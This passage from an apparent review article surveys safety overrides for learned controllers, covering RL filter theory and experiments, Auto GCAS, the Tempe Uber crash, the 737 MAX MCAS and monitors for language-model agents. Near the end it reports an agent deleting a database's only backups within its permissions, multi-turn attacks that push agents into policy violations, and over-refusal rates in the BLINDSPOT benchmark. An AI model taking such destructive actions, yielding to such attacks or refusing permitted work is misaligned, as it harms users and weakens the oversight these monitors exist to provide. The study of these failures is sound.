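There are also technical conditions on the spaces involved. The paper also proves that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments will converge with the filter on if its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold.

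The theorem's demanding assumption is that a perfect filter exists. If a gust of any strength is possible, however unlikely, there may be no action that is safe in every outcome. The safe set is then empty and the theorem does not apply. An override that blocks safe actions fails the second half of the definition. The car 3 m from the wall could never execute +1, whatever it proposed, because its monitor underestimated the brakes, and no training can recover the time lost.

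### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a target without hitting pillars or walls. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square of walls. The team trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

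Two filters used the same learned backup controller. One simulated the robot up to 100 steps ahead under the backup and accepted a proposed action only if the robot could come to a stop. The other used a neural network's estimate of how safe the situation was. One baseline was the same algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trained without a filter, with each run ending at the first violation. Another was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations.

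The simulation-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered policies ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC, and CPO needed much longer training to reach that level. On Circle, the policy trained with the simulation-based filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher return than all the others. Oh et al. suggest that high speed near the walls makes exploration without a filter wasteful in Circle, whereas many routes to the target in Goal are safe anyway.

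The violation counts cover only the task policy's training. Training the backup took another 2 million steps in simulation, although engineers could reuse it for other tasks with the same robot and hazards. Neither filter was provably perfect, so the good returns suggest that an approximate filter can be permissive enough, at least on two simple tasks. How fast a policy learns under a filter is still an open question.

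The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe without the filter. At the edge of the safe set, full braking (−1) is the only safe action, so the filter replaces every proposed action with −1. A policy that proposes +1 there gets the same reward as one that proposes −1, so both can be optimal, even though the first would drive into the wall without the filter.

### Policies that depend on the override

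Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured how often this happens. They trained 880 agents, using 10 random seeds for each of 88 configurations, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The docking override enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached its target. Depending on the configuration, the override either switched to a backup controller or made the smallest correction that would keep the craft safe. It checked safety either against a precomputed safe region or by simulating the backup controller.

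Some agents trained without an override, with or without a penalty for violations. Others trained with an override, either with no penalty, with a small fixed penalty for each step in which it intervened, or with the executed action recorded in place of the one the agent proposed. The team then ran each trained agent 100 times with the override on and 100 times with it off. The table shows the results for two-dimensional docking with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's own actions.

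| Override in training | Penalty for interventions | Docked, override on | Docked, override off | Violations per run, override off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, precomputed | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Switching, precomputed | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Switching, simulated | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Switching, simulated | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Correction, precomputed | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
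| Correction, precomputed | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Correction, simulated | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Correction, simulated | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Minimal correction produced the highest docking rates while it was on, but those rates also fell the most when it was turned off. The agents in the first row docked almost as often without the override but broke the speed limit for most of the approach, so the docking rate alone can hide dependence on the override. Only one of the eight groups was both successful and nearly free of violations with the override off.

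The penalty worked better in three dimensions. With three of the four overrides, penalised agents docked about 90% of the time with the override off and averaged between one and six violations per run. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to rely on the override, that which ones do depends partly on the random seed, and that penalising interventions makes this reliance less likely. They recommend an override that switches using a precomputed region, because it intervenes late and leaves the agent more to explore.

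That ranking of override types is less certain than the finding of dependence. For each override type, the team also trained a separate group with no override but with a penalty for violations. All four groups had the same training, yet their docking rates in two-dimensional runs with the override off ranged from 68% to 93%. Gaps of 20 points in the table could therefore be chance, but a fall from 96% to 19% is very unlikely to be.

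PPO agents trained with the executed action recorded almost never docked, and on the pendulum they balanced for all 200 steps with the override but only about 65 without it. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. Another likely cause is that PPO's updates assume the policy chose the recorded action. SAC, which can learn from another controller's actions, balanced the pendulum equally well either way. However, it rarely docked under any conditions, and the docking rewards had been set with PPO in mind, so the study doesn't show which algorithm suits an override better.

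In three-dimensional docking, the override that made minimal corrections by simulating its backup intervened at every step. Agents trained without it docked in 80% of runs with it off and in 3% with it on. No policy could have done well under this override, so a real filter can fall far short of a perfect one.

### A filter that arrives after training

The opposite mismatch is to train a policy without the override and add it after training. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), using a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends.

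In their method, S2C, Wu's team first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then trains the playing policy with this filter on. The policy receives no description of the filter and no penalty for interventions, so it learns only from what happens. The team compared S2C with four methods that teach safety and play together, then added the same filter to the finished policies from those methods. Each arrow in the table runs from the result without the filter to the result with it, averaged over five training seeds.

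| Training method | Even game: won | Even game: no violation | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation ends the run | 56% → 51% | 84% → 88% | 68% → 46% | 70% → 69% |
| Fixed penalty | 53% → 54% | 76% → 89% | 51% → 42% | 69% → 77% |
| Limit on expected violations (CPO) | 38% → 41% | 65% → 84% | 22% → 31% | 47% → 71% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37% → 45% | 69% → 92% | 63% → 50% | 68% → 76% |
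| S2C, filter on throughout | 77% | 90% | 78% | 88% |

The late filter usually made the robots safer. In the even game it changed their win rates by at most 7 points, but in attack and defence it lowered the win rates of three of the four policies, one of them by 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting their play. The S2C policies had trained with the filter and learned to avoid needless interruptions. They also learned feints and sudden stops earlier in training than the other policies. Wu's team attributes this to the filter, which braked or steadied the robot near danger and so left the policy free to explore ways of winning.

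The paper extends the perfect-filter theorem to two players. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both robots have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both robots are limited to safe strategies. If a robot could gain in the original game by switching to another safe strategy, it could make the same gain in the filtered game, because a perfect filter leaves safe strategies unchanged. That would contradict the equilibrium.

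This guarantee doesn't cover a reckless opponent, and even with the trained filter, about one S2C game in ten included a violation. In the tournament, which included unfiltered players, S2C lost to its strongest opponent by a net 11% of games, while every other method lost to its own strongest opponent by at least 54%. On a real robot facing a person, S2C succeeded in 7 of 10 trials as attacker and 7 of 10 as defender. The next-best method succeeded in 5 and 6, but ten trials per role are too few to establish that S2C is better. Wu and colleagues don't report how S2C plays with its filter removed, so the results are not evidence that its policy is safe on its own.

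### Learning without the override

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, found that an override can also make a task easier to learn. Their policy chooses a control and how long to hold it before the next update, and longer intervals require less communication. If the predicted tilt at the next update is too large, the override applies a backup control for the shortest interval. Each intervention also carries a 100-point penalty. The team compared training with the override and penalty to training with neither, using three seeds for each.

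| System | Average interval with both | Average interval with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Without the override and penalty, the policies updated more often but controlled the machines less well. A measure of how far each machine strayed from its target tripled for the quadrotor and roughly doubled for the cart. The comparison appears to be between separately trained policies, so it doesn't measure what happens when someone switches the override off after training. It also removes the override and penalty together, so it can't separate their effects.

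In a further test, the team replaced the override with an adaptive penalty for the same predicted danger. In three systems the penalty alone was a poor substitute: intervals were 21–52% shorter than with the override, and the planar quadrotor exceeded its tilt threshold on 35% of steps. But on a quadrotor with full three-dimensional motion, the penalty did as well as the override, and a policy trained with neither kept its long intervals, although its tilt roughly doubled. The policy trained with the override never triggered it in the tests, so removing the override after training would have changed nothing in those runs.

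### Why the results are compatible

The studies differ in when the override was on.

| | Override on in use | Override off in use |
|---|---|---|
| **On in training** | A perfect filter costs no performance in the long run (Oh and colleagues) | Some policies fail or break limits (Hamilton and colleagues) |
| **Off in training** | Usually safer, but often plays worse (Wu and colleagues) | Results depend on the task and the penalties (Hamilton and colleagues; Haroon and colleagues) |

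The theorem concerns the top left cell, and dependence on the override belongs to the top right. The two are compatible because the score in the theorem depends only on executed actions, so a policy can reach the best score while leaving its braking to the override. The late filter in the bottom left cell fails for a related reason. It changes the effects of the policy's proposals after the policy has already learned to expect different ones.

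The results in the bottom right cell come from different training conditions, so they conflict less than they appear to. Hamilton and colleagues rated training with a penalty for violations but no override as the most effective method overall. The policies in Haroon and colleagues' study did worse without an override, but they had also lost their penalty. Hamilton's agents also did badly with neither, docking in only 20–47% of two-dimensional runs. Whether a penalty alone is enough remains in dispute, and the answer seems to vary with the machine.

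An engineer who will keep the override in service has good reason to train the policy with that same override, made as permissive as possible. If the override will be removed later, the policy needs a penalty during training each time the override intervenes, and a test without the override that counts both violations and completed tasks.

Engineers can also withdraw the help gradually. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an existing controller chooses most actions at the start of training. The learned policy acts instead whenever the critic rates its action clearly above the best seen so far in that run. Otherwise, it acts at random steps, with a probability that rises to 1 during training, so that by the end it runs alone. Under stated assumptions, the paper gives a lower bound on the probability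 that this policy still reaches its goal and stays there. In simulated control tasks, it did so more often than the methods it was compared with. However, the method enforces no safety limits, so the bound does not rule out collisions on the way to the goal.

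## Overrides in aircraft and cars, including those that acted on wrong information

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and laboratory robots. Overrides have also operated in aircraft and cars for years, but those have mostly overruled people, so their record doesn't apply directly to learned policies.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is conventional software that takes control from a fighter's human pilot when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2014.

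Auto GCAS is a Simplex design whose backup is an automatic recovery. Throughout the flight, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now and compares that path with the terrain ahead. It gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the terrain from a stored digital map, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The pilot keeps control while the predicted path clears the terrain by a set buffer. When the path no longer clears it by that much, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* adds that the pilot can stop a recovery at any time, and that a disoriented pilot can start one by hand.

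The F-16 version always flies this manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance and that it takes little computing. Pilots also recognise it from their own training, which helped them trust the system.

In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student did not respond to cockpit warnings or to three increasingly urgent radio calls from the instructor. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

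### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

Hobbs and colleagues list what the system's three main requirements mean in practice.

| Priority | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | No recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, during aerial refuelling, at a very high angle of attack or at too low a speed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery. |
| 2. Do not interfere | No recovery during landing. The pilot can switch the system off or choose a lower level of protection. |
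| 3. Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain plus its buffer, and stop as soon as the aircraft will clear it. |

Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance, though it seems odd for a collision-avoidance system. It ranks design requirements, whereas the ranking rules described earlier compare actions during operation. A pilot who has to fly very low can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection but avoids needless recoveries. The off switch also increased pilots' trust.

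Engineers used a quantity called time available to decide when a recovery is unnecessary. It is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground, and it increases with the height to spare. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads, and started a hard recovery when they were no longer comfortable waiting. After each run, they rated the recovery's timing and aggressiveness, and their anxiety.

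The designers used these results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time than that counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft fell at an average of more than 900 feet a second, or more than 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

The limit works because engineers can compare it with the behavior of an alert human pilot. A learned policy has no comfort threshold. It might fly safely with one second to spare, or head for the ground without any warning sign, so engineers would need another way to tell which recoveries were needless.

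### The record of lives saved

Air Combat Command reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights before the system entered service. Even if all those recoveries were independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 560, at 95% confidence.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. This count is not independent, because AFRL helped develop the system. In December 2026, an executive at the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, announced that Israel's F-16s would also get the system and said it had saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

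The Air Force and the F-22's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, don't always agree on what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves. Lockheed Martin counts only one, from June 2020, when a disoriented pilot was diving upside down at about 600 miles an hour. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The Safety Center included it because the pilot didn't know the aircraft's height or attitude and would probably have kept descending.

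The F-22 version is also cruder. It is designed to keep the aircraft above a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, so an activation is weaker evidence that the aircraft was about to hit something.

The best evidence that the system helps is the individual rescues of unconscious or disoriented pilots who were seconds from hitting the ground. The rescue totals don't include needless recoveries or crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to work out its error rates. AFRL, which developed the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain, but this figure is not a measured result.

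All these cases involve human pilots, but learned policies may also come to fly aircraft. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA are flight-testing F-16s modified for control by AI, with people supervising. Unlike an unconscious pilot, who doesn't resist a recovery or try to resume the dive, a faulty policy could propose the same dive again as soon as it regained control.

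### Tempe: emergency braking that waited

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running the company's automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The system detected objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's motion in separate stages, so it was not an end-to-end learned policy. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds before the crash.

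| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2–2.5 s | About 45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible. The system recognises an emergency and holds back its braking. |
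| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The pause ends. The system sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

The sensors had worked. But each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

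Uber had deliberately built in the one-second pause, which it called action suppression. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During the pause, the system could check the hazard or look for another path, and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

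After the pause, the system would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car would slow gradually. A harm-limiting override instead brakes hardest when a collision is unavoidable.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay in braking mattered. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. It needed almost 27 m to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking the system allowed, so it could not have stopped in time. Braking at 7 m/s² immediately would have slowed it to about 17 mph by the point of impact, but with the limit on how fast the braking could build up, it would still have been going about 35 mph. Removing only the pause would therefore have made little difference by then.

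The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no rule for which command should take priority if both systems tried to brake.

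Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Automatic braking started 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. The car avoided her in 17 cases, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace. The car was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function.

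The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had relied on the operator as its main safety override, but she had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving, retained the tracking history of reclassified objects, and allowed its own system to brake up to its limits even when braking could not prevent a collision.

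### The 737 MAX: an override that kept acting

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function in the Boeing 737 MAX, was conventional software with too much power over the pilots and too little information. Faulty sensor readings made it push down the noses of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

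Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If the measured angle was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees to lower the nose. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could act again if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

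Indonesia's final accident report (2019) found that the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew eventually lost control. A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the day before and stopped the nose-down movements by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor.

According to Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019), the left sensor's reading on the Ethiopian flight jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off, while the right one showed about 15. The crew cut power to the stabiliser motor but could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. When the electric trim was working again, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down one final time.

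The arbitration rule let the pilots override MCAS each time, but only for a few seconds. Each new activation started from the stabiliser's current position, so nose-down movement accumulated whenever the pilots corrected less than MCAS had added. In safety recommendations issued in September 2019, the NTSB also criticised Boeing's simulator tests, which exposed pilots to unintended MCAS activations without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The accident crews had to recognise the problem amid several warnings at once.

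Before the US Federal Aviation Administration let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the information MCAS uses and limited its authority. MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time that angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. The limits on authority matter even with better sensors, because they let the pilots recover if MCAS acts wrongly.

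### Cars with a learned driver and a rule-based safety stack

Some newer cars apply an override to a learned policy. Nvidia presented one such design in January 2026 for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car that the driver must still supervise. An end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into a driving plan, does most of the driving. A conventional stack with separate, rule-based stages runs alongside it.

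Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" selects either the network or the conventional stack to drive. The network drives if the evaluator determines that it can handle the situation confidently, and otherwise the conventional stack takes over. This is a form of switching in which the fallback is a complete driving system, so the car can continue its trip instead of stopping.

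Waymo said in December 2025 that a learned policy generates the trajectory for each of its driverless taxis, and that a separate onboard validation layer checks the trajectory before the car follows it. The car has no human driver to take over if both the policy and the validation layer are wrong.

These are the companies' descriptions of their designs, and we can't tell from them how often either override intervenes, how often it is right, or what the learned driver would have done without it. Waymo publishes crash rates for its driverless cars, but these reflect the whole service, including its choice of roads and its remote staff. A low crash rate could come from a policy that hardly ever needs the override, or from an override that keeps correcting a poor policy. To show which, Waymo would have to release its intervention logs or test the same policy in simulation with the validation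 layer off.

### Checking the override's inputs

The two MAX accidents show why an override needs more than one kind of check on its inputs. A plausibility check could have rejected the Ethiopian aircraft's reading of 75 degrees, far beyond anything an airliner reaches in normal flight. It might have accepted the Lion Air reading, because a value 21 degrees too high can look like a real approach to a stall. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed both faults.

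Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the revised MCAS shuts off when they do. Auto GCAS follows the same principle, and Hobbs and colleagues describe hardware and software tests for single faults that could feed it wrong information. Shutting off is sensible when a competent pilot can fly on without the override. In a driverless car it would leave the learned policy with no override, so the car needs a third source to show which sensor is wrong, or a way to stop that doesn't depend on the doubtful sensor.

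Separate sensors may not be independent. Volvo's and Uber's radars, for example, were expected to interfere with each other. The main technical problem in Tempe was that the software misinterpreted good measurements, which better sensors would not have fixed. One defence against that kind of error is to interpret the same data a second time, using a simpler method.

### Synergistic Simplex

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, developed a safety layer of this kind for cars. It builds on their earlier Perception Simplex, which detects obstacles with a classical geometric algorithm instead of a neural network. The algorithm doesn't classify an obstacle. It only has to establish that something is there, and it provably detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height *y* satisfies

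*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* 0.2 m, for example, the layer would be certain to detect an obstacle 1.2 m tall from 50 m away. The car is then safe at any speed from which it can stop within that distance. If the learned driver misses an obstacle, Perception Simplex brakes to a full stop.

That layer has no data on where the lanes are, so it is conservative and may stop the car for an obstacle beside its path. Synergistic Simplex is designed to reduce such false alarms by letting the learned driver and the safety layer exchange information.

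When a proposed action fails the safety check, the safety layer sends the violated constraints, such as the position of a missed obstacle, back to the learned driver, which then proposes another action. The car executes the new action if it passes the same check; otherwise, the safety layer brakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that this exchange is safe under the usual assumptions of the Simplex architecture. The published algorithm has no deadline for the second proposal, but a real car would need one because it keeps moving while it waits.

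The safety layer uses the learned driver's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety engineers usually forbid overrides from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues allow it if the output is independent of the function that the override guards, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Lane detection qualifies, but an earlier processing stage that supplies the obstacle detector does not, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the override that guards it.

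They calculate the effect with three probabilities. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error leads directly to an unsafe plan, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error also misleads the safety layer. If only obstacle detection fails, both Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex prevent the unsafe plan. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the probability of an unsafe plan is

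- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no safety layer,
- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

With *f*₁ = 0.5, *f*₂ = 0.8 and *f*₃ = 0.5, these are 90%, 50% and 70%. The lane information therefore makes the override less conservative but reduces protection when both functions fail. Bansal and colleagues accept this because neither design guarantees safety in that case.

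How often it happens depends on whether the two failures tend to occur together. In the paper's tests, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. The outputs are independent by the paper's definition because neither feeds into the other, but a fault in the shared data could still corrupt both.

The main tests used the driving simulator CARLA and an existing end-to-end driving model, TransFuser++. To imitate a missed obstacle, the team recorded the model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each result in the table comes from 10 runs.

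| System | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time, completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

Both safety layers prevented every collision, and using the lane information avoided most of the needless stops. When an obstacle was in its own lane, no car completed the route, because the run ended once emergency braking stopped the car.

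TransFuser++ can't accept external constraints, so the team tested the request for a new proposal separately, with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. In 29 of 39 runs (74%) with an obstacle in the car's lane, the planner changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop, and the car completed the run. Nobody has yet tested both directions together in one car.

The method assumes that every sensor works, so it does not protect against bad ones. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary and that lane detection is correct in the tested scenarios. Its obstacle detector might have helped in Tempe, because it would not have mattered whether the software classified the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle. But she was walking into the car's path from the next lane. Until she reached the car's lane, about a second and a half before impact, the lane rule would have required only releasing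 the throttle.

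## Overriding the actions of language-model agents

A language model can also be the learned policy. Working as an agent, it carries out a task through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file, send a payment or change a cloud server. The model writes each request and ordinary software executes it, so an override can check the call and stop or change it before it runs.

Much of the earlier design also applies to language-model agents. The tool call is the proposed action, a monitor judges it, and the fallback may be a safer call, a person or another model. Needless interventions are a problem here too. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) warns that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly, so false alarms can lead to missed detections.

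### No equation for what happens next

The car's safe set came from an equation of motion. A language-model agent usually has no such equation, because nobody can calculate what a company will lose when a folder is deleted. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models agents as control systems, treating tool use as a form of switching and slow tools as delays. But it sets the term for ambiguity in language to zero and leaves it to later work.

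That ambiguity can determine whether a call is harmful. In an example from He and Yu, an agent that has to free disk space finds a folder called "/backups/active/". It interprets "active" as meaning that the backups are still being compiled and deletes them, but they were the database's only restore points. The command was valid and within the agent's permissions, so a check of its form would have allowed it.

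*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists ways that agents differ from the programs that classical monitors guard: the monitor's test may be a fallible judgement, the agent's actions may have irreversible effects, and untrusted text can steer what the agent proposes. Any guarantee therefore either assumes that the tests are correct or puts a statistical limit on the risk.

Reversibility can partly replace the safe set. As in the Simplex architecture, the monitor can check whether recovery would still be possible after the call. Deleting a database that has a working backup passes this test, but sending a confidential email doesn't. In *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), the agent submits a plan with every irreversible step marked, and a monitor checks the plan before any tool runs.

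### The lightest response that prevents the harm

In *BLINDSPOT*, a benchmark for agents on long tasks, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) list nine possible responses to a risky call. They suggest comparing the responses when the decision is made and choosing, from those that would prevent the harm, the one with the smallest downside.

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer database to a new server. It has copied the data, and its next call would delete the old database. The monitor finds that nobody has compared the two copies and that no other backup exists. The table shows six responses, from lightest to heaviest.

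| Response | Effect on the migration | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Finishes | Lost if the copy is incomplete |
| Warn | Finishes, unless the agent changes its plan | Lost if the agent ignores the warning |
| Narrow the scope | Shop moves to the new server, old database stays | Safe |
| Ask the user | Waits for an answer | Safe if the user knows whether the copy is complete |
| Require approval | Waits for an authorised person | Safe if that person checks |
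| Block | Stops before the deletion | Safe |

Narrowing the scope preserves most of the task. The override lets the agent connect the shop to the new server and make the old database read-only, but delays the deletion. If orders are missing, engineers can recover them from the old copy. This costs a few days of storage, so it is justified under the expected-cost threshold at a lower probability of harm than a block. After someone has compared the copies, an authorised person can approve the deletion, and the shop can keep running in the meantime.

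A safety override can't always replace an agent's tool call with a narrower one. If the agent is about to pay the wrong person, sending half the money is still a mistake, so the least intrusive useful response is to ask the user.

Blocking can also cause harm. If the agent had taken the shop offline for the move and the override then blocked every further call, the shop would stay offline, like the robotaxis that stopped in traffic. The override therefore also needs a way to restore service, such as reconnecting the shop to the old database. That works only while the old database exists, which is another reason to hold back the deletion.

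### How well agents restrain themselves

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, which might make a separate override unnecessary. BLINDSPOT measures how well 13 models restrain themselves. Each agent gets tools, a set of policies and a task in a simulated workplace, such as a finance department. Another model plays the user, who either makes a legitimate request or tries over many turns to get the agent to break a policy. The benchmark has 35 scenarios and 22 types of attack, with more than 2,500 runs averaging 14.7 turns each.

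The tools change a simulated environment, so the benchmark can record what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Each run gets one of five labels: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal, or indeterminate, which means that a problem such as a broken tool prevented a result. An unsafe completion corresponds to a missed detection and an over-refusal to a false alarm. The table shows five of the models.

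| Model | Attacks ending in unsafe completion | Legitimate tasks completed | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 94% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 72% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 84% | 16% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 61% | 33% |

Mistral Large 3 was the worst of all 13 models on all three measures, so refusing more often did not make it safer. The figures for Llama can't all be right, because each run has only one label but Llama's completed and refused tasks add up to 107%.

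Asif and colleagues paired attacks with nearly identical requests that the policy allows, to distinguish good judgement from blanket refusal. In one pair, the attack asks for a confidential report to be sent to an outsider without approval, and the permitted request asks for it to be sent to an authorised colleague. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 95% of the permitted requests and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74%.

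Unsafe completions became more common as conversations went on. GPT-4o's rate was 5% when the test stopped after one turn and 22% over the full conversation. It refused at first in 57% of attacks, but 27% of those attacks still ended in an unsafe completion. An override therefore has to check every call, even after the agent has refused once.

Asif and colleagues compared their final labels for the benchmark's runs with labels from simpler methods, which also gives some evidence about what a monitor should look at.

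| Evidence used | Unsafe completions missed | Over-refusals missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's final response only | 22% | 18% |
| Judgement by a language model | 11% | 9% |
| Fixed checks on actions and policies | 7% | 14% |
| Fixed checks and model judgement | 3% | 4% |

Fixed checks were better than model judgement at finding harm but worse at recognising needless refusals. The final labels came partly from these same methods, so the percentages are not independent measures of accuracy. They also describe labelling after the event, which is easier than deciding before a call runs.

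### Rules that run before each call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing fixed checks. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. For example, a rule can check before any bank transfer whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, require the user to confirm the transfer. The override can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or report the broken rule to the model so that it can choose another action.

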